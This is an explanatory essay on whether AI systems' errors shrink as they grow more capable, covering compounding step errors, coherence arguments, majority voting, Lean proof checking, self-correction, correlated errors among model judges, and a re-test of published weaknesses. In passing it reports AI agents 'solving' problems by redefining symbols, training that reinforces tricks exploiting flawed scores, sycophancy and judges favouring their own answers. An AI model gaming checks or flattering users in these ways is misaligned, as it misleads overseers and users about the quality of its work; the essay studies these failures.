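| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

Making errors ten times rarer lets an agent take on tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. An improvement in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% could be the difference between an agent that needs constant supervision and one that can work alone for hours, even though it may look minor on a test of single questions. Rojas notes that a model with a single-attempt accuracy of 96% to 98% could fail most tasks with many steps. At 97% per step, it would fail more than half of tasks with 23 or more steps.

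The formula often underestimates an agent's chance of success, because its assumptions rarely hold exactly. Many mistakes do no harm, and an agent may notice and correct others. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes, its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. AI systems could hardly have produced machine-checked proofs that refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis if 1% of the steps had contained uncorrected mistakes.

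Clustering also raises the success rate. Suppose an agent averages 99% per step because it makes no errors on 90% of its tasks and gets 90% of steps right on the rest. It would complete at least 90% of its 100-step tasks, compared with the 37% the formula predicts from its average. The average error rate per step is therefore not enough to predict how an agent will do on long tasks.

### The argument that inconsistency is costly

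Some researchers expect sufficiently capable agents to remove their own inconsistencies, because being inconsistent is expensive. The usual illustration is a money pump. Imagine a tenant who prefers Leeds to York, York to Hull, and Hull to Leeds, and who will pay £100 to move to a city she prefers. She lives in Leeds. A landlord with a flat in each city offers her three moves:

1. She pays £100 to move from Leeds to Hull.
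2. She pays £100 to move from Hull to York.
3. She pays £100 to move from York to Leeds.

She is now back in her original flat with £300 less, although she approved of every move. The landlord can repeat the offers until her money runs out.

The tenant's preferences break a rule called transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. It is one of four conditions in a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. The theorem concerns preferences between gambles, and the other three conditions are:

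- **Completeness.** For any two gambles, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble with a 30% chance of A to one with a 30% chance of B, provided that the other 70% is the same in both. The same holds for any other percentage above zero.

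An agent that meets all four conditions behaves as if it assigned a number, called a utility, to every outcome and always chose the gamble with the highest average utility.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems able to improve themselves will tend to become agents of this kind. Such a system would notice that circular preferences waste resources it could use for its goals, and would have a reason to change itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the related argument in *Coherent Decisions Imply Consistent Utilities* that if an agent's choices can't be explained by consistent utilities and probabilities, it is losing something it values. A more capable agent should be better at spotting such losses.

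The argument holds even when nobody is trying to cheat the agent. A company's purchasing agent that switches between two suppliers whenever it reconsiders the decision will pay the cost of switching each time.

Random answers can be costly for a similar reason. Suppose a shop's chatbot is equally likely to quote £90, £100 or £110 for the same bicycle. A customer who asks three times and accepts the lowest quote pays £93.33 on average, so the shop loses £6.67 per sale compared with always quoting the average price of £100. A shop owner who noticed this would make the chatbot stick to one price.

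Capable agents may not have to become fully consistent. The tenant could remember where she started and refuse the third move, which would protect her from endless losses without changing her preferences. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has argued that agents can also avoid such losses without complete preferences. Suppose someone can't rank a job in Paris against one in Rome, even if the Paris job comes with a €100 bonus. She might swap Paris with the bonus for Rome, then Rome for Paris without the bonus, and end up €100 worse off. She can prevent this by never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down.

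Removing an inconsistency also takes effort that may not be worthwhile. People have inconsistent preferences, but others seldom exploit these to take all their money. An agent with limited time might achieve more by pursuing its goals with slightly inconsistent preferences than by first making those preferences fully consistent. The argument therefore gives capable agents a reason to remove inconsistencies that cause significant losses, but not necessarily all inconsistencies.

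There is some evidence that consistency improves with capability. In Lee and colleagues' experiments on moral dilemmas, the larger model in each of three families gave more consistent advice when the wording changed. However, these models did not become more consistent in the way Omohundro predicted, by examining and repairing their own preferences, so the result supports the argument only indirectly.

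Consistency would also not make an agent correct. An agent could be wrongly certain that a bridge is safe and still have perfectly consistent preferences about crossing it, so nobody could take its money by offering it a cycle of trades. Even the strongest version of the argument implies only that an AGI will stop contradicting itself, not that it will be free of errors.

### The hot mess theory

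In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the hot mess theory of intelligence, which holds that more intelligent systems are usually less consistent. He argued that people are the most intelligent animals, yet they pursue conflicting goals, change their minds and sabotage their own plans. He also argued that a more intelligent system is more complex, which should make it harder to keep all its behaviour directed at a single goal.

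Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea with a small survey, which Hägele and colleagues describe. Four people each listed examples of one kind of thing: AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five others ranked all 60 examples by intelligence, and six more ranked them by coherence, meaning how well their behaviour fitted a single consistent set of goals. He did not tell the participants what he expected. In each category, the examples ranked as more intelligent were generally ranked as less coherent.

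The survey measured impressions, and Sohl-Dickstein treated it as a pilot study. The participants were his acquaintances, with similar scientific backgrounds, and they disagreed widely about coherence, though not about intelligence. They may also have mistaken complicated goals for a lack of goals. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so, because people understand a smaller share of its behavior.

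A less coherent agent might still achieve more if its ability is greater. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share of that ability it applies coherently. If ability doubled from 10 to 20 while the coherent share fell from 80% to 60%, effectiveness would rise from 8 to 12. The theory is therefore compatible with more capable systems making fewer mistakes overall.

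### Measuring the random share of errors

*The Hot Mess of AI*, by Hägele and colleagues including Sohl-Dickstein, used measurements instead of impressions. It defines "error-incoherence" as the share of a model's total error that comes from variance. This is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its errors are purely random.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models, all from 2025 or earlier. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being shut down.

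In every setting Hägele and colleagues tested, a larger share of models' errors was random when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was true both when they compared questions that needed short and long reasoning and when they compared a model's shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

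Their explanation for this pattern is that an agent's choices affect the situation it faces next, so small random differences can build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. Two copies of a coding agent might open different files first, form different theories about a bug, and make completely different repairs. Averaging several answers removes much of this variation on a multiple-choice question, but an agent can't average actions it has already taken, such as sending an email.

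The results for larger models were mixed. On the general-knowledge test, randomness accounted for a smaller share of the error in larger Qwen3 models when questions were easy. On the hardest questions, that share stayed the same or rose with model size, although the trend was noisy. Two other model families gave broadly similar results, with some exceptions, and larger models were more accurate throughout.

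Hägele and colleagues also built an artificial task to study the effect of size. They trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million adjustable numbers, to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface by taking small steps downhill. Each network then had to take 2,048 steps on its own from thousands of different starting points. The larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point, but their systematic error shrank faster than the scatter of their end points, so scatter made up a larger share of the error that remained.

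### Why the random share can rise as errors fall

A rising random share can look like a sign that models are getting more erratic, but it does not have to be. The coding tasks show this most simply. Suppose a model's repair passes a particular software test in a share q of runs. Scoring a pass as 1 and a failure as 0 gives

- error = 1 − q
- squared bias = (1 − q)²
- variance = q(1 − q)

For a single test, the random share of the error is therefore q(1 − q)/(1 − q), which equals q. The table compares a weak model with a strong one on the same test.

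| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that pass the test | 20% | 90% |
| Error | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Squared bias | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Variance | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Random share of error | 20% | 90% |

The strong model makes one eighth as many errors, so anyone who wanted the test to pass would choose it. Its variance is also lower. A larger share of its error is random only because its bias has fallen proportionally more than its variance.

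The random share of error can also fall as a model improves. Suppose a model passes each of ten tests 90% of the time and always fails an eleventh. Its total error is 10 × 0.1 + 1 = 2, of which 10 × 0.09 = 0.9 is variance, so the random share is 45%. If it learns to pass the first ten tests every time, only the constant failure is left and the share drops to zero. Whether the share rises or falls depends on which kind of error disappears first.

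On the coding tasks that took more actions, the models generally passed fewer tests, yet the random share rose. For a single test, a lower pass rate means a lower random share, so the rise means that the models' failures on longer tasks were more often intermittent, affecting some runs and not others. Such failures show that the model can do the step but can't be relied on to get it right.

### Objections to the measure

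Critics of the paper argue that its measure has little to do with what people normally mean by incoherence. A broken program that replies "Tuesday" to every question scores 0 and so counts as perfectly coherent. A nearly flawless model with a squared bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001 scores 99.9%, though most people would call it highly consistent. The measure also doesn't capture whether a model contradicts itself within a single answer or has conflicting goals.

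Hägele and colleagues accepted part of this criticism and made their wording more precise. They now say that the measure describes what a model's errors are like, not how often it makes them, and that total error falls as models get larger. They defend the measure as a way to predict whether advanced systems will fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving unpredictably. They argue that companies work hard to reduce the number of errors but do not specifically train models to make the remaining ones more or less consistent.

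Another objection is that models reason for longer on harder questions, where they may simply be guessing. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question removes much of this problem, but perhaps not all. For some questions, a short argument can justify only one or two answers, while a long argument could lead to any of the possible answers. Longer attempts at these questions would vary more because of the question, whatever model was answering it.

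Uncertainty could also cause both the long reasoning and the inconsistent answers. A person who is unsure which of two medicines to take will deliberate longer and is more likely to choose differently on another day, but the deliberation doesn't cause the inconsistency. One of the paper's experiments supports this interpretation. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger budget for reasoning, accuracy improved and the random share of error fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If long reasoning were the main cause of inconsistency, that share should have risen.

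Critics also doubt that the results reveal much about systems far more capable than those tested. The relationship with model size is inconsistent even among models from 2025, and the smaller networks in the artificial task failed because they lacked the ability to do it, which is different from having the wrong goal. To complete projects lasting several days, an agent must keep track of its plans and stick to them, and the measure does not capture this kind of coherence.

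Neither the theory's supporters nor its critics expect a more capable system to make more random mistakes on a given task. They disagree about which errors will remain when a very capable system fails. Hägele and colleagues make an exception to their own prediction. Their tasks had well-defined right answers, so training aimed the models at roughly the right target. If developers instead train a system on a flawed measure, Hägele and colleagues expect its random errors to shrink as it becomes more capable, while the error caused by the measure remains. Such a system would give the same wrong answer every time, so asking it again would not help.

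## How AI systems catch and correct their own errors

Asking a system the same question again helps when its mistakes are random, because the right answer will usually come up more often than any wrong one. Engineers have long used this principle to build machines more reliable than their parts. It also supports the strongest argument that AI could become almost free of error, which is that a model can make many mistakes as long as something catches them before they matter.

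### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The computers of the early 1950s contained thousands of vacuum tubes, any of which could fail. In his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to get reliable results from such parts.

His simplest method is to run three copies of a machine and accept whatever answer at least two of them give. Suppose the question is yes-or-no and each copy is wrong with independent probability η. Then

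chance that the majority is wrong = 3η²(1 − η) + η³ = 3η² − 2η³

Suppose three copies of a system vote on an answer, and each is independently wrong 10% of the time. Exactly two are wrong 2.7% of the time and all three are wrong 0.1% of the time, so the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. Adding more copies lowers the error rate further, but only if they make different mistakes.

| Number of checkers, each wrong 10% of the time | Majority wrong if errors are independent | Majority wrong if all make the same mistakes |
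|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 10% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 10% |

Voting increases errors if the checkers are wrong more often than right. If three independent checkers are each wrong 60% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 65% of the time.

The component that counts the votes can also fail. If it reports the wrong result with probability ε, and the machine takes a vote after every operation, the error rate settles slightly above ε, at about 1.03% when ε is 1%. If ε is 1/6 or more, errors build up until the output is no better than a coin toss.

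Von Neumann got below this limit with a design that never relies on a single component. Each signal travels along a bundle of wires, and the signal counts as a yes if at least 93% of the wires carry a pulse and as a no if at most 7% do. With components that fail 0.5% of the time, an operation goes wrong about 3% of the time if each bundle has 1,000 wires, but only about three times in ten billion if it has 10,000. A designer can make the chance of failure as small as necessary by adding wires, though it never reaches zero.

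Von Neumann's idea of using redundancy to protect against errors was impractical with the technology of his time. He calculated that a computer with 2,500 tubes would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for an average of eight hours between errors. The idea is more practical for AI because running a language model several times is much easier than building thousands of copies of a computer.

### A million steps without an error

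Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to get a small language model through a very long task. They chose Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that got 99.9% of moves right would typically make a mistake within the first thousand or so.

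The system handled each move separately:

1. A new call to the model, GPT-4.1 mini, received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It had to return one move and the resulting position.
2. The system discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
3. It collected answers until one of them was three votes ahead of every other.
4. It passed the winning position to the next call.

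The system made every move correctly. To see why voting was so effective, suppose each answer is right with independent probability p and, in the worst case, all the wrong answers are the same. The chance that the right answer is the first to lead by k votes is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The table gives the resulting chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right.

| Error rate of a single answer | No voting | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
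|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | almost 0 | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 34% | 98.9% |

Even if single answers were wrong 10% of the time, requiring a lead of eight votes would give a 98% chance of finishing without an error. The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task would need only slightly more votes per step.

Discarding overly long or badly formatted answers helped keep the errors independent. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. When Meyerson and colleagues kept the long and badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than expected by chance. Even with those answers discarded, a few steps were unusually hard for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

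The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, each step was tiny, and known rules determined the right move. The system could also check whether two answers matched exactly. An ordinary computer program can solve the puzzle too, so the result is evidence about reliability rather than problem-solving.

A single difficult step could have ruined the run. If the model gave the same wrong answer to one step 60% of the time, voting until one answer led by three would choose the right answer only 23% of the time, compared with 40% for a single answer. Many tasks also have no obvious division into small steps with definite answers. Someone planning a school curriculum, for example, has to keep the whole plan in mind when choosing each part. Meyerson and colleagues have had promising early results with models that divide up the work themselves, but only on multiplying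 large numbers, where the rules are again known. They consider it an open question whether some important problems can't be split up in this way.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Taking a vote among a model's answers works only if the right answer is the most common one. If a program can check whether an answer is right, the model needs to produce a right answer only once. A model that succeeds on 1% of independent attempts has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once in 500, and the program can discard the wrong answers.

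Formal verification uses a program to check mathematical proofs and some software for errors. The best-known tool is Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks them. The check is the same whether a mathematician or an AI model wrote the proof, and regardless of how many earlier attempts failed.

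Fallible models have produced very long proofs without mistakes by having a computer check their work. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its model Claude wrote in Lean over 11 days, largely without human help. Andrew Wiles's original proof ran to 129 pages. Claude's version contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code, according to Anthropic's technical account. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an undetected mistake, the proof would contain about 13 on average.

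The method also works for new results. The same month, OpenAI's model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that this was only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved. Lance Fortnow's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that OpenAI wrote out the whole result in Lean. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician working on related problems, held back one of his own results because Lean had not finished checking it.

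A proof checker is software, so it can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean that let a few lines of nonsense pass as a proof of the theorem. For a piece of text taken from an impossibly distant position, Lean's logical definition gave an empty text, but its compiled code gave the entire original. Combining the two results "proved" that an empty text was the same as a non-empty one, and anything can be proved from such a contradiction.

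The false proof exploited a bug outside Lean's kernel. It worked only by adding an assumption that Lean's compiler could be trusted, and this assumption appeared when the researchers had Lean list what the proof relied on. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and also passed two independent checkers, so it could not have exploited this bug.

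A more likely problem is that the formal statement does not mean what people think it means, as a reader pointed out in the discussion on Computational Complexity. Someone stating Fermat's Last Theorem might carelessly write that for every n above 2, some positive whole numbers do not satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, when the theorem says that none do. The careless version is trivially true, since 1 + 1 is not 1, and Lean would accept a one-line proof of it. The DeepMind agents that "solved" 34 problems by redefining the symbols exploited a similar mismatch between the formal statement and its intended meaning. So a person still has to read the statement and its definitions, but this is usually far less work than reading the proof.

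The gap between a formal statement and its intended meaning is often larger outside pure mathematics. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* notes that engineers have used tools like Lean to verify cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems. If a programmer asks for a verified program that sorts a list of names, but specifies only that the output must be in alphabetical order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement. Requiring the output to contain the same names as the input fixes the problem, but nobody knows how to write an equally complete specification of safe driving or good medical care.

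### Revising an answer without new evidence

For most questions, no program can recognise the right answer, so the simplest alternative is to have the model check its own work. This can do harm as well as good. If a model is right with probability a, corrects a share f of its wrong answers and spoils a share s of its right ones, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × s

Suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 questions right. On review, it corrects 30% of its 20 mistakes, a gain of six, but changes 10% of its 80 right answers to wrong ones, a loss of eight. Its accuracy falls to 78%. A net gain becomes harder to achieve as the first answers improve. At 95% accuracy, a model that corrects 30% of its mistakes benefits from review only if it changes fewer than about 1.6% of its right answers to wrong ones.

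Experiments on whether AI models can correct their own errors have had mixed results. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which models that reviewed their reasoning without outside feedback failed to improve their answers. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found significant gains from self-correction, especially on complex tasks, though the gains were steadier when models could consult outside sources.

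Silver, Sun and colleagues inserted mistakes into models' written reasoning and found that the models often corrected them as they continued (*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, 2025). However, inserted mistakes may be easier to notice than natural ones, because the model would probably not have written them itself, whereas it gave its own mistakes a relatively high probability when it wrote them.

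Whether more thinking helps also depends on how the model went wrong. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, looked at how uncertain models were about each token of their reasoning, and used this to predict which answers would be wrong. They distinguished two patterns:

- **Committed failure.** The model settles on a wrong approach early. Its uncertainty in the early part of the reasoning predicts failure best, and including the later part makes the prediction worse.
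- **Persistent uncertainty.** The model never settles on an approach, so the prediction keeps improving as more of the reasoning becomes available.

Their predictions held in 20 of 23 combinations of models and tests in mathematics, science and coding. They had excluded combinations in which models failed too rarely or too often for the method to work. The distinction between early commitment and persistent uncertainty matters because a model that commits early may reach the same wrong answer on every attempt, and a vote among its attempts then makes that answer look more trustworthy. A persistently uncertain model's attempts tend to disagree, so a vote can reveal the problem.

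In Anthropic's hacking incidents, too, fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5 judged the evidence better than the copy that had already decided it was in a simulation. This suggests giving the review to a copy that has not seen the original reasoning. But when Jiang and colleagues removed the earlier conversation and left only the latest draft and the feedback on it, models' final success did not reliably improve.

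### Using correct feedback

A model also needs to be able to act on a correction. *Feedback Friction* (2025) gave models high-quality feedback over several rounds and found that their accuracy levelled off below what they should have been able to reach. To make sure the feedback was accurate, Jiang and colleagues used requirements that a program could check exactly, such as a certain number of words, or particular words in particular places. After each draft, the program listed every requirement the text still failed to meet, and the model had up to eight revisions to fix it.

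| Model | Texts that met every requirement |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 72.6% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 56.0% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 17.4% |

The scores include texts that were correct on the first try, so they don't measure revision alone. But differences in the first drafts can't explain all the gaps. When the researchers gave pairs of models the same drafts to revise, the smaller Llama model succeeded 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points more often than three other small models. Models that failed often repeated an earlier draft exactly. One Qwen3 model typically left the word count unchanged when told to add up to 20 words or remove up to ten.

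The two best models almost always succeeded, which suggests that the strongest systems no longer have much trouble using exact feedback, at least on short texts. Getting correct feedback is harder for them.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Developers often use a second model to check the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers will both accept a false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

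chance that both accept a false claim = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose one checker accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept only 0.5% of false claims. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises this to about 2.5%. If the weaker checker also makes every mistake the better one makes, both accept 5%, so using the two together catches no more false claims than using the better one alone.

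Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Among 349 models tested on another set of questions, most of which had ten options, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

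Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models become more capable, they could therefore make fewer mistakes, but other models could be less likely to catch those that remain. The study also found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake.

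Adding more models does little to solve this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 items in each of three sets. In the first two sets, they had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, they chose the likelier of two explanations. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is roughly

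k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

On the first set, φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

| | First set of sentences | Second set of sentences | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent votes that nine judges were worth | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Accuracy of the panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
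| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Predicted accuracy if judges were independent | about 94% | about 92% | about 96% |

These figures may exaggerate how often the models made real mistakes. The "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people chose, and Kohli deliberately included many items that divided them. On those items, the models may have agreed on a reasonable reading that most people didn't choose.

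Models fail together even in mathematics, where answers are clearer. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems and found 17 that every model got wrong, so no method of choosing among their answers could score above 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%, which left room for improvement. But in a separate test on a mixed set of questions, programs that tried to pick the best model for each question achieved almost none of the possible gain. Some of the 17 problems might have had faulty answer keys, which would make every model appear wrong.

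The format of the questions makes a large difference. For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model chose the right answer. When Chen removed the options from 79 such questions, every model failed on ten of them. With only a few options, some model in a large group is likely to choose the right one, if only by luck.

Using models from different companies to check each other may help less than people expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models that anyone can download, inferring from their internal activity which claims they accepted. Errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.26) than between models from the same family (0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another way of reading the internal activity, it was higher, at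 8.9% compared with 8.4%. The accuracy of the two models mattered more than whether they came from the same family.

Researchers can detect some of the mistakes that AI models share without knowing the right answers themselves. Gorbett and colleagues showed models pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventty-two". If two models each accept both claims, they must share a mistake, because the claims can't both be true. The method misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, and more consistent models make a larger share of their mistakes this way.

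A check is more likely to be independent if it works differently from the model it checks. A calculator, a thermometer, or a program that runs the model's code does not share a language model's misconceptions, so AI systems with access to tools have a large advantage over systems that can only consult other models.

### Which errors a system can catch

An AI system's prospects for removing errors depend heavily on how its work can be checked. Some tasks, such as proving theorems, solving puzzles, and scheduling flights so that no aircraft is in two places at once, have a reliable verifier that takes little computation to run. A verifier is a procedure, program or model that checks whether an answer is correct. On these tasks, a system can make as many attempts as time and computing power allow and release only an answer that passes. The remaining errors come from faults in the verifier or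 the specification, and from problems the system fails to solve, though it can report those failures instead of guessing.

Other tasks give feedback that is late or noisy. A doctor may not find out for years whether a treatment worked, and a patient who recovers might have done so anyway. If a new treatment raises the success rate from 90% to 91%, a trial needs about 13,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. A more capable AI system might design a better trial or find an early sign of success, but it can't observe a five-year outcome in a week, so it will make some mistakes before it has enough evidence to correct them.

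For a third kind of task, people disagree about what counts as an error. No verifier can determine which fairness criterion a court should use, or how a city should balance quiet streets against cheap housing.

An AI system that builds appointment software for a hospital can check immediately that the software never books two patients into the same slot. It will take months to learn whether the software reduces missed appointments. The hospital has to decide whether urgent cases should always come before people who have waited longest, which is partly a question of values.

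### AI that improves its own training

AI systems already do a growing share of AI research. A system that improved its own training could create good verifiers for more tasks by writing formal specifications and building simulators and tests, which are often too expensive for people to produce. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem suggests how quickly such costs can fall. Each new verifier would also provide a way to train later models.

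This process would be less reliable where the system had to judge its own progress. Suppose a model answers 10% of questions wrongly, and a similar model checks the answers before they become training data. The checker accepts 95% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. About 6.6% of the accepted answers are then wrong, down from 10%. But the mistakes that pass are the ones the two models share, so checking again with the same model would remove few of them, and training on them would reinforce them. Training could also reinforce tricks that exploit a flawed test score.

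Von Neumann noticed the same danger in machines that take their own outputs as inputs. He warned that such a machine "remembers its mistakes, so to speak, and thereafter perpetuates them." He proposed repeatedly mixing up the wires to keep errors independent. An AI system that trains its successors would need evidence from outside the cycle, such as proofs, experiments and the judgements of people who do not rely on the same models. It could gather more of this evidence than people can, and interpret it better, but in cases like the hospital's trial it would still have to wait for the results.

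## Which known weaknesses have disappeared in newer models

Another way to find out whether errors disappear as AI systems improve is to check whether newer models still make the mistakes that researchers documented in older ones. Many well-known weaknesses, including some that people still mention as things AI can't do, faded within about 15 months of publication, though a few have gotten worse.

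### Fifty findings tested again

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, revisited 50 widely cited findings about language models, on subjects from sycophancy to cultural bias. They used 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. These included large and small models, some that anyone can download and some that only their makers can run.

For each finding, they estimated how much of the original effect was left:

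1. They ran the same test on the models in the panel and measured the effect.
2. They fitted a trend line to show how the effect changed with the models' release dates.
3. They compared the line's value on 30 September 2026 with the effect in the original paper.

This gives the relative effect, e:

e = (fitted effect on 30 September 2026) / (effect in the original paper)

If e is 1, the effect is as strong as in the paper, and if e is 0, it has disappeared. A finding has "expired" if e is 0.2 or less. Suppose a paper reported that models abandoned 60% of their correct answers when a user objected. If the trend line has since fallen to 9%, e is 0.15 and the finding has expired, even if one model in the panel still abandons 40%.

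| Verdict | Findings | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | Miscounting letters, inventing citations, overlooking facts in the middle of a long text |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% | Social biases, failing at questions that combine two facts, inventing names of software packages |
| Persists | 8 | 16% | Mostly distortions of preference and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | Judges favouring their own answers, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven "random" numbers |

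Most of the weaknesses that have disappeared were failures of ability. Newer models can count letters and do arithmetic in bases other than ten. Some lapses in behaviour have also faded, such as including private details from a meeting in its summary, or refusing to answer more often in Arabic than in English. Earlier models preferred research abstracts written by AI, but the trend now points towards a preference for human-written ones, which could be a new bias.

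Some weaknesses have lessened but not disappeared, including limits that seem to come from how models store what they learn. One is the "reversal curse", in which a model can name an actor's mother but can't say whose mother she is. Models are also still somewhat vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass their safety rules, and to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads.

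Distortions of preference and judgement have lasted better, but most of these findings also faded. Only three of ten findings about models as judges, reviewers and raters persisted or strengthened. By comparison, five of nine findings about reasoning expired, as did six of 11 about sycophancy and deception.

Sycophancy has only partly disappeared. Models have largely stopped abandoning correct answers when challenged, but their praise depends more than before on what the user prefers. This is probably because developers can check whether a model kept a right answer, but judge praise partly by ratings from people who enjoy it. The tendency to abandon correct answers may not be completely gone, either. The University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* describes tests in which seven models gave way to misinformation over a conversation,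 and says that one-off exchanges might not reveal this.

Research by Jinming Yang and colleagues supports the finding about judges. They tested 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce a model's preference for its own answers and could increase it, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). Judges' uncertainty may account for some of the apparent preference.

The third strengthened finding is that models asked for a random number choose some numbers far too often. This might be because training concentrates a model's probabilities on the best-scoring answer, which helps with almost everything except choosing at random. A model with access to tools can easily work around the fault by running a random number generator.

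### Fabricated citations since GPT-3.5

In 2023 William Walters and Esther Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews. They checked every work it cited and found that 55% of the citations were fake. *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews* (Chelli, 2024) used a different method. It tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard on finding studies for 11 reviews of research on shoulder injuries, and counted a reference as invented if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. GPT-3.5 invented 39.6% of its references, GPT-4 28.6% and Bard 91.4%.

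Queen and Zou gave Walters and Wilder's prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that the models rarely invented citations, though some still did. Commenting on the study in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) describes the rate for the best models as at or approaching zero.

This is consistent with Kalai and Vempala's theorem, which gave no reason to expect that models would keep inventing references. But models in the HalluHard tests still often cited real sources that did not support their claims. Someone who checks only whether each reference exists would conclude that the problem had nearly gone, when part of it had shifted to this subtler error, which takes longer to detect.

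### How much the record says about AGI

About four in five of the findings have faded, but for several reasons this doesn't mean that an AGI will have no weaknesses. The first is that published weaknesses may fade faster than unpublished ones. When a paper shows that models can't count the letters in a word, developers hear about it, users repeat the test, and examples of it enter the training data.

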